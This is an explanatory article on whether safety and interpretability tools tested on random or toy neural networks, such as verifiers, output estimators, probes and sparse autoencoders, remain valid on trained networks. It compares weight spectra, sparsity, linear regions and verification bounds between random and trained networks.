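# Whether safety and interpretability tools tested on random or toy networks work on trained ones

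## What does a test on a random or toy network show?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure fits to data. Nobody can tell what the function will do just by looking at the weights, so researchers have built tools that check a network's behaviour or try to explain it. They often try a new tool first on a network that has random weights, is very small, or was made so that they already know the right answer. Whether the result holds for an ordinary trained network depends on what the tool is for and exactly what its makers claim.

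### A network as a formula

The simplest design is the layered network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). It takes a list of n numbers, x, multiplies it by a table of weights W₁, applies a simple function φ to each number that comes out, multiplies by the next table, and so on. With two hidden layers the whole network is

M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)).

The usual choice for φ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of φ for a given input are the activations of that layer's neurons, and n is the width. Without φ, the tables would be equivalent to a single table, and the network could compute only a linear function. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use networks of this form in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. One of their networks, with four hidden layers and width 256, has five tables and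 327,680 weights. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, also alternates weight tables with simple nonlinear functions, but it has other parts as well.

Training starts from random weights. The standard recipe for ReLU networks, from *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), draws each weight independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to a neuron. This choice keeps the variance of the signal constant from layer to layer. A neuron sums n products of a weight and an activation, so if each weight has variance s, the sum has variance n·s times the average squared activation. ReLU sets negative sums to zero. Because the sums are distributed symmetrically around zero, the average squared activation is half the variance v of the previous layer's sums. The next layer's variance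 is then n·s·v/2, which equals v only if s = 2/n. Any other choice multiplies the variance by the same factor at every layer, so the signal grows or shrinks exponentially with depth. For one network with ten convolutional layers, He and colleagues calculate that a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 makes the training signal about 17,000 times smaller than their recipe does by the time it passes back from the tenth layer to the second.

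Training then adjusts each weight in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error on the data. After many steps the weights depend on the data and on one another, whereas the calculation above was short because the weights were independent. How far trained weights end up from random ones has to be measured. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and colleagues work, shows one consequence. The activations in a wide random network are nearly Gaussian, so small corrections to a Gaussian approximation are enough, but training can make a few specific, more intricate deviations matter a great deal.

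### The tools

A verifier tries to prove that a network has some property on every input in a given set. In the common test case, the set contains every image that differs from a given image by at most ε in each pixel, and the property is that the correct label keeps the highest score. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample, or no answer. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) calls a verifier sound if no counterexample exists whenever it claims a proof.

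A weight-based estimator instead estimates a network's average output. Wu and colleagues' method starts from the distribution of the inputs and propagates a summary of it through the network layer by layer, without running the network on any inputs. The summary consists of statistics called cumulants. The first is the mean, the second is the covariance, and the higher ones are zero for a Gaussian. The alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the outputs.

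The other tools are for interpretation. A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as each pixel, by how much it mattered to the output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to express a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction and its activation are together called a latent. An SAE often has tens of thousands of latents, so researchers have a language model write an explanation of each one and then score how well the explanation predicts where the latent is active. Researchers use circuit analysis to look for a part of the network that carries out a given behaviour, typically by switching off everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains.

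People use verifiers and estimators to study properties that a function has whether or not it was trained. For example, a network with random weights has an average output, and an estimator should be able to find it. But people mostly use saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuits to describe what a network has learned, and a network with random weights has learned nothing.

### Three uses of an artificial network

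That makes a random network useful as a control, a comparison that lacks what the researcher is looking for but is otherwise as similar as possible. The best-known example comes from neuroscience.

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested 8,064 small blocks of the scanned volume for a difference between photographs and rest, at a threshold that chance alone would pass one time in a thousand. Sixteen blocks passed, some of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would give about eight if the blocks were independent. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no blocks passed. They also found that 67 of 260 brain-scan studies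 from 2008 in the journal *NeuroImage* had not made this correction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks. In the narrow sense, a dead salmon is a full analysis that returns an explanation for a system containing no relevant mechanism. The paper collects reported cases for saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuit methods. Correcting for the number of tests removed the false positives in the fish study, but it does not solve the harder cases in neural networks, where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a network with random weights.

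In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the explanations scored about equally well. If a score is the same with and without training, a high score is not by itself evidence of what the model learned in training.

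Text has structure before any network processes it, though, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve or even amplify that structure. A latent that responds to one particular word in a random transformer may therefore describe the activations accurately, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to learning. The tool only has to find nothing *learned* in a random network, and designing a control that isolates what training added takes some care.

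An artificial network can also serve as a test case with a known answer. Verifiers need such cases because on hard questions there is often no way to tell which verifier is right. Zhou and colleagues describe an example from the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers. One tool, Marabou, reported proofs for an entire benchmark on which no participant could find a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound. Zhou and colleagues then trained 26 networks to misclassify a total of 206 chosen inputs, while making these errors hard to find with the standard search for counterexamples. Any verifier that claims a proof for one of these cases is wrong, and the test exposed bugs in Marabou and two other leading tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

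*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the test that requires no training. Edoardo Manino, of the University of Manchester, generated 100 random logical formulas, half of which have a solution, and encoded each one in the weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Half of each network evaluates the formula, and the other half rejects any input that is not made of zeros and ones. The verification question therefore has the same answer as the logic problem, and Manino knows that answer in advance.

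A tool's failure on a random or toy network is decisive, but a pass is weaker evidence because it shows only that the tool handles the cases somebody thought to build. A tool that returned nothing for every network would pass all the controls, because they check only that it finds nothing where there is nothing to find.

ARC also uses random networks as the first step of a theory, which it compares to a proof by induction. Random networks are (part of) the base case, because they are the simplest networks and because every trained network began as one. The inductive step would revise the estimator after each step of training, using some form of advice about the structure that the training step added to the weights. ARC expects this to be much harder than the base case. Some results already go beyond random weights, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports progress on trained networks with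 two layers. But in a later overview of the agenda, a researcher at ARC conceded that the group did not fully understand any non-trivial problem about identifying structure and feeding it to an estimator.

A good result on random networks can therefore count for or against a tool. Wu and colleagues wanted an estimator that beats sampling on random weights, and theirs does. Without that result, ARC would have no base case. Heap and colleagues found that SAE scores also held up on random weights, which counts against them. The scores would mean more on trained models if the SAE explanations had failed on random ones.

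### What has to carry over

A proved guarantee carries over to trained networks most easily, provided that it covers every network. A verifier's soundness proof assumes nothing about where the weights came from, so it applies to trained and random weights alike without further experiments, but the software that implements the verifier still needs testing. In the main track of the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. Among those eight, the number of such answers ranged from one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for Agate, an early work in progress.

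A proof about a network may also fail to hold on a real computer because of rounding. Proofs usually concern exact numbers, while computers work with a limited number of digits. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of a computer's arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Random test networks would be unlikely to reveal this weakness, because they aren't built to exploit it.

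Some theorems resemble such a guarantee but are much weaker. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, their best method matches the accuracy of sampling in less time by a factor of n. The proof is for polynomial φ, though they expect it to extend to others such as the ReLU. But the error in the theorem is an average over random draws of the weights. A trained network's weights are very unlike a typical random draw, so the estimate for that network can be very inaccurate even when the average error is small. Wu and colleagues write that the method has good guarantees only for networks at initialisation. Showing that it works on trained networks would require either a theorem about trained weights or measurements on them.

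Only measurement can show whether a performance figure, such as a speed or a typical error, carries over to trained networks. These figures vary even among random networks. At width 256, the best versions of the estimator beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they do worse than sampling once they track cumulants up to the fourth order.

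A verifier's running time can also change when the function a network computes does not. Relusplitter, whose output is one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list, rewrites a network into another that computes the same function but is harder to verify. It makes more neurons unstable, meaning that they could be on or off within the set of inputs under test. A time measured on random weights is therefore little guide to the time on trained ones. A time from one trained network may not be a good guide to another, either. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of the questions about one trained image classifier and on 1.3% of those about another. The two had the same architecture and the same kind of training images, but their training and the questions allowed for different sizes of pixel change.

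A claim about what a network has learned needs the most evidence. The result has to beat a control, not just chance. For probes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the quantity of interest as the trained network's gain over the same architecture with random weights, since much of what a probe can read is already in the input. Even a clear gain shows only that the activations contain the information. To show that the network uses it, a researcher has to intervene on the activations and show that the output changes. A test on a network with a known mechanism helps show whether the tool misses things that are there.

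All this would establish a reading for only one trained network. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a trained model is a snapshot of a process, and that findings often depend on the particular run. SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds can learn different features. When researchers identify a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, they typically don't know whether it also exists in the next size up, or in GPT-2 Small retrained from a different seed.

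## How do trained networks differ from random ones?

One measure of the difference is how likely a random draw of the weights is to produce a trained network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI, estimates the volume of nearby weight settings that give similar behaviour. A random draw is less likely to land in a smaller volume. The volume shrinks as a language model trains, and networks that overfit their data have smaller volumes than networks that generalise well.

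But a single number like this doesn't show what has changed, and a tool may be sensitive to only one of the changes. Researchers have looked most closely at the singular values of the weight matrices, the share of active neurons, the regions where the network is linear, and the distribution of activations.

### Weight spectra

A weight matrix stretches some input directions more than others. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches them. The weight spectrum is the distribution of these singular values.

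The singular values of a large random matrix follow a predictable distribution. If an m × n matrix has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and m is no larger than n, its singular values lie between σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m), according to the Marchenko-Pastur law. For a square matrix with entry variance 1/n, this range is 0 to 2 regardless of the matrix's size, and the density at ν is √(4 − ν²)/π, a quarter of an ellipse. With the variance of 2/n that He and colleagues recommend for ReLU networks, the upper limit is 2√2, or about 2.83.

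Suppose training adds one learned direction, 3uvᵀ, to the square matrix whose entries have variance 1/n, where u and v have length 1. The added part turns v into 3u and maps anything perpendicular to v to zero. Nobody could see it by looking at the entries, because if n is 1,000, a typical random entry is about 0.032 in size and the addition changes it by about 0.003.

The largest singular value does show it. When the input is v, the learned part produces 3u and the random part adds a vector of length about 1, nearly perpendicular to u, so the output has length √(9 + 1), or about 3.16. The matrix stretches a slightly different input direction even more, because the random part then also contributes along u. The exact value for a large matrix depends on the strength of the learned part, θ. Let G(s) be the average of s/(s² − ν²) over the singular values ν of the random part. A singular value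 s above the edge must satisfy θ·G(s) = 1. For the density above, G(s) = (s − √(s² − 4))/2, so s = θ + 1/θ. With θ = 3, the largest singular value is 3 + 1/3, well above the edge at 2.

The solution exists only if θ is greater than 1. A weaker learned direction produces no outlier because its singular value falls within the range of the random ones. An outlier is good evidence that a matrix has structure, but a matrix without outliers may still contain weak learned directions.

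Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for such outliers in three language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. In a transformer, the Query and Key matrices determine which other words the model draws on when it processes a word, and the Value and Attention-Output matrices determine what information it takes from them. In all three models, the Query matrices had larger outliers than the Attention-Output matrices, which stayed much closer to the random law. In Pythia, the outliers were also larger and more numerous in block 20 than in block 2, which is nearer the input.

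Staats and colleagues also tested whether the outliers are related to the data. They compared the directions that each matrix stretches with the main directions in which the activations vary, scoring a perfect match as 1. At initialisation, the match was no better than chance. After 1,000 training steps, the most stretched directions had begun to line up with the activations in every type of matrix in the Pythia block the researchers tracked, although the Attention-Output matrix later lost this alignment. In one BERT matrix, the outlying directions scored above 0.5, whereas a random direction in that 768-dimensional space would score about 0.1.

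This alignment is separate from the spectrum. Replacing a trained matrix's directions with random ones, while keeping all its singular values, would remove the link to the data. This is a weakness of controls that preserve only the spectrum.

Training also changes the smallest singular values. Some matrices have outliers below the range expected from a random matrix, and in Pythia's feedforward layers these line up with the activations only late in training. When Staats and colleagues removed groups of singular values from BERT and Pythia, performance fell most when the group lay outside the random range, at either end. Removing the small values did the most damage after fine-tuning. A tool that treats all but the largest directions as noise would therefore discard part of what the network learned.

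### Heavy tails

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, who study neural networks with random matrix theory, make the stronger claim that the upper part of a well-trained matrix's spectrum follows a power law, replacing the pattern of a random bulk with a few outliers. Under this law, the number of eigenvalues (squared singular values) near λ falls off as a negative power of λ, so very large values are much more common than in any random matrix with independent Gaussian entries.

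*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes five stages that a matrix goes through, plus a failure stage. The matrix starts out random-like, then a few of its singular values move past the edge of the main group and become distinct spikes. Next, the edge itself spreads into a tail, which finally becomes a power law. In the sixth stage, rank collapse, the matrix fails by losing many of its directions. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reports that the shift from random-like to heavy-tailed holds across different networks and datasets.

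The spectra of trained networks depart from the Marchenko-Pastur law, but it is harder to show that they follow a power law specifically. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) compared power-law, log-normal and exponential fits on the Query, Key and Value matrices of transformers. The minimum requirement for calling a tail heavy is that a heavy-tailed distribution fits it better than an exponential does. One Value matrix, in the first encoder layer, met this requirement for every dataset and architecture in the study, and the paper singles it out as unusually consistent. "Heavy-tailed" therefore describes some matrices, and applying it to a whole network is risky.

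The eigenvalues of a random matrix also depend on its shape. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) plots the eigenvalue distribution expected for random matrices with 4,000 rows and between 4,000 and 16,000 columns. With entries scaled to variance 1/n, the eigenvalues run from 0 to 4 for the square matrix and from 0.25 to 2.25 for the widest. A single number that summarises the spectrum may therefore differ between two layers only because one is wider, so each trained matrix needs to be compared with a random matrix of the same shape.

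Martin and Mahoney's work attracted attention mainly because the power-law exponent of a model's weight spectra predicts how well the model performs, and *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) tries to explain why. This correlation is not evidence that a probe, a verifier or an SAE will work better or worse on the model.

### Activation sparsity

In a random ReLU network, about half the neurons are active for any given input, because each neuron's weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive.

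Training makes neuron activity in transformers much sparser. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) tracked the feedforward layers of T5-Base, a Google language model that uses ReLU. The share of active neurons fell from about 50% at the start of training to 2.7% on average at the end, ranging from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. In a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, it ended at 6.3%. Dead neurons don't explain this, since every neuron in T5's first layer was active for at least some inputs, though about 93.5% of them were active less than a tenth of the time. Larger models were sparser, and in a T5 with 32 layers, many middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active.

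Training also increases the share of zeros in more recent models, though the exact figure differs. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured two language models that use squared ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for the same inputs as ReLU. In a small model with 162 million parameters, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training. In Nemotron-H-8B, an Nvidia model, it was 92.7%, and among the layers they list it ranged from 86.5% to 97.2%. Penalizing active neurons during training can raise the share much further. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way, in which fewer than 30 neurons per layer are active on average.

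Networks can develop this sparsity even when their data contains nothing to learn, so sparsity alone isn't evidence that a network has found a compact description of its data. When Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on images with entirely random labels, every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. Sparsity also appeared when they replaced the images with random pixels, and even when they generated new random images and labels throughout training, so that the network never saw the same pair twice and had nothing to learn or memorise. They suspect that the training process itself causes the sparsity, and they show in a simplified model that the first training steps push activations down.

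Sparse activations therefore suggest that a network has been trained, but not that it has learned anything useful. If a tool that works better on sparse activations does well on a trained transformer and badly on a random one, the reason may be the sparsity rather than anything useful the trained transformer learned. Testing the tool on a network trained on random labels would help to tell these explanations apart.

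How far the finding extends depends on the activation function. Most current language models use smooth functions such as SiLU or GELU, which hardly ever give an exact zero, so counting zeros is useless. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) instead set the smallest activations to zero and recorded what share they could remove while the model kept 99% of its accuracy. In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, this share tended to grow with the size of the model, but it varied from task to task. The measure can't be used on a random network, which performs at chance level and has no accuracy to lose. The results therefore show that large trained models can do without many of their activations, but not how much of this is due to training.

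### Linear regions

A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and as long as no neuron switches, the whole network acts as a single linear function. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a linear region. Two neighbouring patterns can give the same linear function, but this is rare enough to ignore when counting regions. Mathematicians have used the number of regions to measure how complicated a network's function is.

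That number can be very large. The standard example is Matus Telgarsky's hand-built network, which computes a sawtooth. It starts from a single tent, 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. If one tent feeds into another, the result has two teeth, because the output of the first tent passes through the whole range from 0 to 1 twice. Each further layer doubles the number of teeth. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the size of this network as 3n + 4 neurons for 2ⁿ teeth, so 34 neurons are enough for 1,024 teeth.

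Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number of regions along a line at initialisation grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, however the neurons are arranged in layers. A new region starts only where some neuron's input sum crosses a threshold, so a neuron could add many regions only if its sum crossed that threshold many times. With random weights of the usual size, the sum changes too gently for that, and each neuron adds roughly one region. A random network with 34 neurons would therefore have about 34 regions along a line.

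The sawtooth is also fragile, because each tooth splits in the next layer only if it reaches that layer's turning point at ½. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights, most of the teeth disappeared. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) points out that regions always survive a small enough change in the weights, so high counts are not isolated flukes, but in a deep sawtooth that change may have to be very small.

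A second paper by Hanin and Rolnick, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), extends the result to more dimensions. On a plane, a random network with N neurons has about N²/2 regions, or 4,608 for 96 neurons, and the paper's experiments match this estimate. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones in some of these experiments.

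These low counts apply to lines and planes, so a network may still have many regions in total. When a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the bound on the total is 2 to the number of neurons, which doesn't rule out any possible count. This is the case for a network with 96 neurons that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images with 784 pixels each.

Training had little effect on the region counts in these experiments. On MNIST, the number of regions along a line fell slightly at first and then recovered, staying within a small factor of the number of neurons. The distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks on tasks that extra regions should help with, such as memorising random labels, and the count rose only slightly. By this measure, a small trained network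 is much more like a random network than like the sawtooth. Hand-built networks like the sawtooth therefore test a tool on functions that training is unlikely to produce.

It is less clear how general this is, because Hanin and Rolnick used small, fully connected classifiers. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) found that changing the training objective can change the number of regions almost tenfold with the same architecture. They trained networks on MNIST and counted regions on a plane through three images. An ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and was 88.0% accurate. SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching altered copies of an image, had 4,297 and was 83.5% accurate. On images of clothing, the classifier had 78,178 regions and SimCLR had 8,080.

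The number of linear regions may also overstate how nonlinear a network is, because neighbouring regions with nearly the same linear function are, for most purposes, one region. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of trained networks in which many neighbouring regions were this similar.

### Where the regions go

The total number of linear regions can stay about the same while the regions move. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) counted the neurons that switch within a small neighbourhood of each data point. For a verifier, these would be the unstable neurons. The count first falls, then rises until the network fits its training data, and then falls again, often long after the accuracy has stopped improving. In this last phase, the boundaries between regions gather near the decision boundary,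 where the network changes its answer, and leave large linear regions around the data points.

For one network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the final fall began after about 10,000 steps. Hanin and Rolnick may have seen only a dip and a recovery on MNIST because they stopped training before this fall. With their usual batches of 128 images, 20 passes through the 60,000 training images take about 9,400 steps.

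This migration depends on the architecture. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, removed the first fall and weakened the last one in a small image classifier. In a larger network with batch normalisation, trained on the full ImageNet dataset, the count near the data kept rising and Humayun and colleagues saw no sign of migration. The pattern also depends on how far training moves the weights. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) distinguish "lazy" training, where the weights stay so close to their starting values that the regions hardly change, from training where the network learns new features and the regions move a lot.

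Humayun and colleagues noticed that as regions move away from the data, the network also becomes harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. This is a correlation over time, but some theory supports it. Patel and Montúfar prove that a low density of boundaries near the data limits how much the function can vary there. They also connect the regions to the spectra by bounding this density using the ranks of the weight matrices, so a network whose matrices use only a few directions can't have many boundaries near its data.

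A verifier checks small neighbourhoods around data points, so the density of regions near the data is likely to matter more than the total number. In a random network, no training has placed the decision boundary sensibly or moved the regions away from the data.

### Activation distributions

The input to each neuron in a wide random network is close to Gaussian because it is a sum of n products, none of which dominates. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) builds on a more exact version of this result, in which the departures from a Gaussian shrink in proportion to 1/n.

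This result applies to fixed inputs and random weights. An estimator of average output instead deals with one fixed set of weights and many random inputs. A similar argument about sums applies if the weights are typical random ones, but the two distributions need not match, and they differ in deep ReLU networks.

The reason is that such a network makes different inputs more alike with each layer. If the first-layer sums for two unrelated inputs have correlation 0, and the weights are scaled so that each sum has variance 1, then each activation after the ReLU has mean 1/√(2π) and mean square ½. The correlation between the second-layer sums is the squared mean divided by the mean square, which is 1/π, or about 0.32. By the same calculation, it rises to about 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 in the next three layers. Dunbar and Aaronson show that it approaches 1 as depth increases.

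By the fifth layer, about two thirds of the variance in the sums is common to all inputs. With the weights fixed, each neuron's sum is still roughly Gaussian across inputs, but its mean is usually well away from zero. A neuron whose mean is a typical distance above zero is on for about 93% of inputs, and one whose mean is equally far below zero is on for about 7%. Half the neurons are on for any given input, but they are mostly the same neurons each time. In the first layer of trained T5, by contrast, almost all the neurons are off for most inputs.

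The argument for a Gaussian needs independent weights, so it fails after training. But sparsity alone doesn't prove that the sums are no longer Gaussian. A Gaussian centred 1.93 standard deviations below zero is positive 2.7% of the time, which matches the average that Li and colleagues found in T5. Detecting a departure from a Gaussian requires measuring the higher cumulants or how neurons vary together.

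The evidence for structure in how neurons vary together is stronger. Staats and colleagues found that weights align with activations, which means that trained matrices amplify the directions in which the data vary. Szatkowski and colleagues measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread, in Gemma and Llama models. Larger models had lower effective rank relative to layer width. The study did not include random networks, so it shows a trend among trained models but not how much training contributes. Whether this kind of structure ruins an estimate depends on which cumulants the estimator tracks and which ones the network's output depends on.

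### Which difference matters to a tool

Almost all of these measurements compare networks with each other, and none tests a tool. Training changes the spectra, the sparsity and the regions at once, so if a tool works on random networks but fails on trained ones, any of these differences could be responsible.

To find the cause, researchers have to change one property and keep the others fixed. Relusplitter does this with unstable neurons, and its effect on verifiers is direct evidence that these neurons matter for verification. There is no equally direct evidence here that heavy tails or a low region count make a network easier to verify or interpret.

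Testing a tool on networks trained on random labels is another way to separate the causes. These networks go through the same training process as ordinary ones and end up with sparse activations and similar region counts, but they memorise their labels without learning anything general about images. If a tool gives the same results on both kinds of network, it is probably responding to the effects of optimisation, which a comparison with untrained networks alone would not show.

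## Is a random network harder or easier to verify than a trained one?

Neither random nor trained networks are always harder to verify. Random weights make the easily computed bounds that verifiers rely on very loose, which makes proofs harder, but they also put counterexamples close to most inputs, where a quick search can find them. Training can make a network nearly impossible to verify or nearly trivial, depending on the training objective.

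*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja et al., 2020) treats verification as a maximisation problem. Given a network f, a set of inputs X and constants c and β, the verifier must decide whether the largest value of c·f(x) over X is at most β. To check that a classifier keeps its answer across X, the verifier does this for each wrong label, with c·f(x) set to that label's score minus the right label's score and β set to 0. An exact verifier always finds the answer if it has enough time. A relaxed verifier replaces the maximum with an upper bound that is easier to compute, so its proofs are valid but it may fail to prove something true. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and most researchers believe none exists.

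### Bounds and branches

Interval bounds take the least computation. If each input to a neuron lies within r of a central value, the neuron's weighted sum differs from its own central value by at most r times the sum of the absolute weights. It differs by that much in the worst case, when every input moves by r and all the moves shift the sum in the same direction. The verifier applies this rule layer by layer until it reaches the output.

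Interval arithmetic doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs. For example, if an input x is between −1 and 1, the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) add up to |x|, which can't exceed 1. But each neuron can reach 1 on its own, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 for their sum.

The intervals also show which neurons the verifier can simplify. If a neuron's sum can't be negative, the verifier can drop the ReLU because it does nothing. If the sum can't be positive, the verifier can replace the neuron with zero. The remaining neurons are unstable, and the verifier may have to check the on and off cases separately for each one. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, which is more than a billion for k = 30.

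Branch and bound can avoid working through most of these combinations. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole input set, and stops if the bound settles the question. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, and bounds the output again in each. It drops the settled cases and splits the others further. In the example, splitting at x = 0 gives the correct bound of 1 on both sides.

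A verifier needs fewer splits when its bounds are tighter. A common way to tighten interval bounds is to enclose the graph of each unstable ReLU in a triangle. If the sum s lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output is at least 0, at least s, and at most u(s − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, so the verifier doesn't need to split.

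The triangle is the tightest convex shape around a single ReLU if the verifier uses only the neuron's sum. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that it can still be too loose by an amount proportional to the number of inputs, because it doesn't account for which inputs make up the sum. They derive tighter bounds that treat the inputs individually.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works through an example network with two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs. The verifier has to prove that the first output always exceeds the second. The initial bounds guarantee only that the difference is at least −0.166, but the proof needs it to be above 0. Solving a linear program raises the bound to −0.094 and shows that one hidden neuron is always on. The verifier then splits on another neuron. When that neuron is off, the difference is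 at least 0.0001, which proves this case. When it is on, the bound hardly improves, and the verifier has to split again.

### Bounds on random weights

Intervals grow quickly in a random network. At width 256, He initialization gives the weights a standard deviation of √(2/256), or about 0.088, and an average absolute size of about 0.071. The absolute values of the 256 weights into a neuron therefore sum to about 18, so each matrix multiplication increases an interval's radius about 18 times. The ReLU then halves the radius on average. It leaves the radius unchanged for neurons that are always on and reduces it to zero for neurons that are always off, and these are equally common with random weights. It also halves the radius of unstable neurons on average. The radius therefore grows about ninefold from one hidden layer to the next.

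Suppose the inputs have a typical size of 1 and each may change by 0.01. The radius of the sums is then about 0.18 in the first hidden layer, 1.6 in the second and 15 in the third, while the sums have a standard deviation of about 1.4. About 10% of the neurons look unstable in the first layer, about 75% in the second, and nearly all from the third layer on.

Most of these neurons look unstable only because the bounds are loose. Near any given input, a ReLU network without biases computes g·x, where g lists the slopes of the output with respect to each input. With the same random weights, the 256 slopes have a standard deviation of about 0.088 at any depth, because the recipe preserves the size of the slopes going backward through the network as well as the size of the signal going forward. Their absolute values add up to about 18. If few neurons switch, the worst possible change of 0.01 per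 input therefore moves the output by about 0.18, however deep the network is. The same argument applies to each hidden neuron, so only about 10% of each layer should actually be unstable. With four hidden layers, the interval at the output is about 6,600 times too wide.

Making the weights about nine times smaller would keep the radius constant, but it would also shrink the signal ninefold at every layer. Sparse weights would help. If each neuron had only three non-zero random weights, scaled up to preserve the signal, their absolute values would add up to about 2, and after the ReLU the radius would no longer grow.

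Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much a network can magnify a change in its input, have a similar weakness. The simplest bound is the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values. In the random network with four hidden layers, each of the four square matrices contributes a factor of 2√2 and the output weights contribute √2, giving a bound of 64√2. The gradient at a typical input has length √2, so the bound is 64 times too large there. Training adds outlying singular values, which raise the bound. They may also raise the network's actual sensitivity, depending on whether each layer stretches the directions that the previous layer stretched.

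### Adversarial examples without training

The slopes also explain why counterexamples lie so close to the inputs of a random network. The output g·x is a sum of 256 terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is about 0.088 × 16, or 1.4. Someone trying to change the answer can choose the sign of each input's change so that the effects all add up, making the total effect 18 times the change per input. The inputs have a typical size of 1, and for half of all random networks, changing each by about 0.05 is enough to reverse the sign of the output.

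This calculation assumes that the slopes hardly change along the way, which is plausible in a wide network because such a small step switches only a few per cent of the neurons in the first layer. The effect grows with the number of inputs, because aligned changes add up in proportion to that number and random ones only in proportion to its square root. With 784 pixels, the required change falls to about 0.03, or less if most pixels are dark.

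This argument doesn't depend on learning, so high dimension alone can make a network fragile. Trained networks may not be fragile for the same reason, because the distance to a counterexample depends on how far the right answer's score leads the others and how steeply the scores change with the input, and training changes both. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier of handwritten digits. A verifier proved that 94.33% of the test images keep their correct label when every pixel may change by up to 0.1. Changes of that size would overturn most of a random network's answers.

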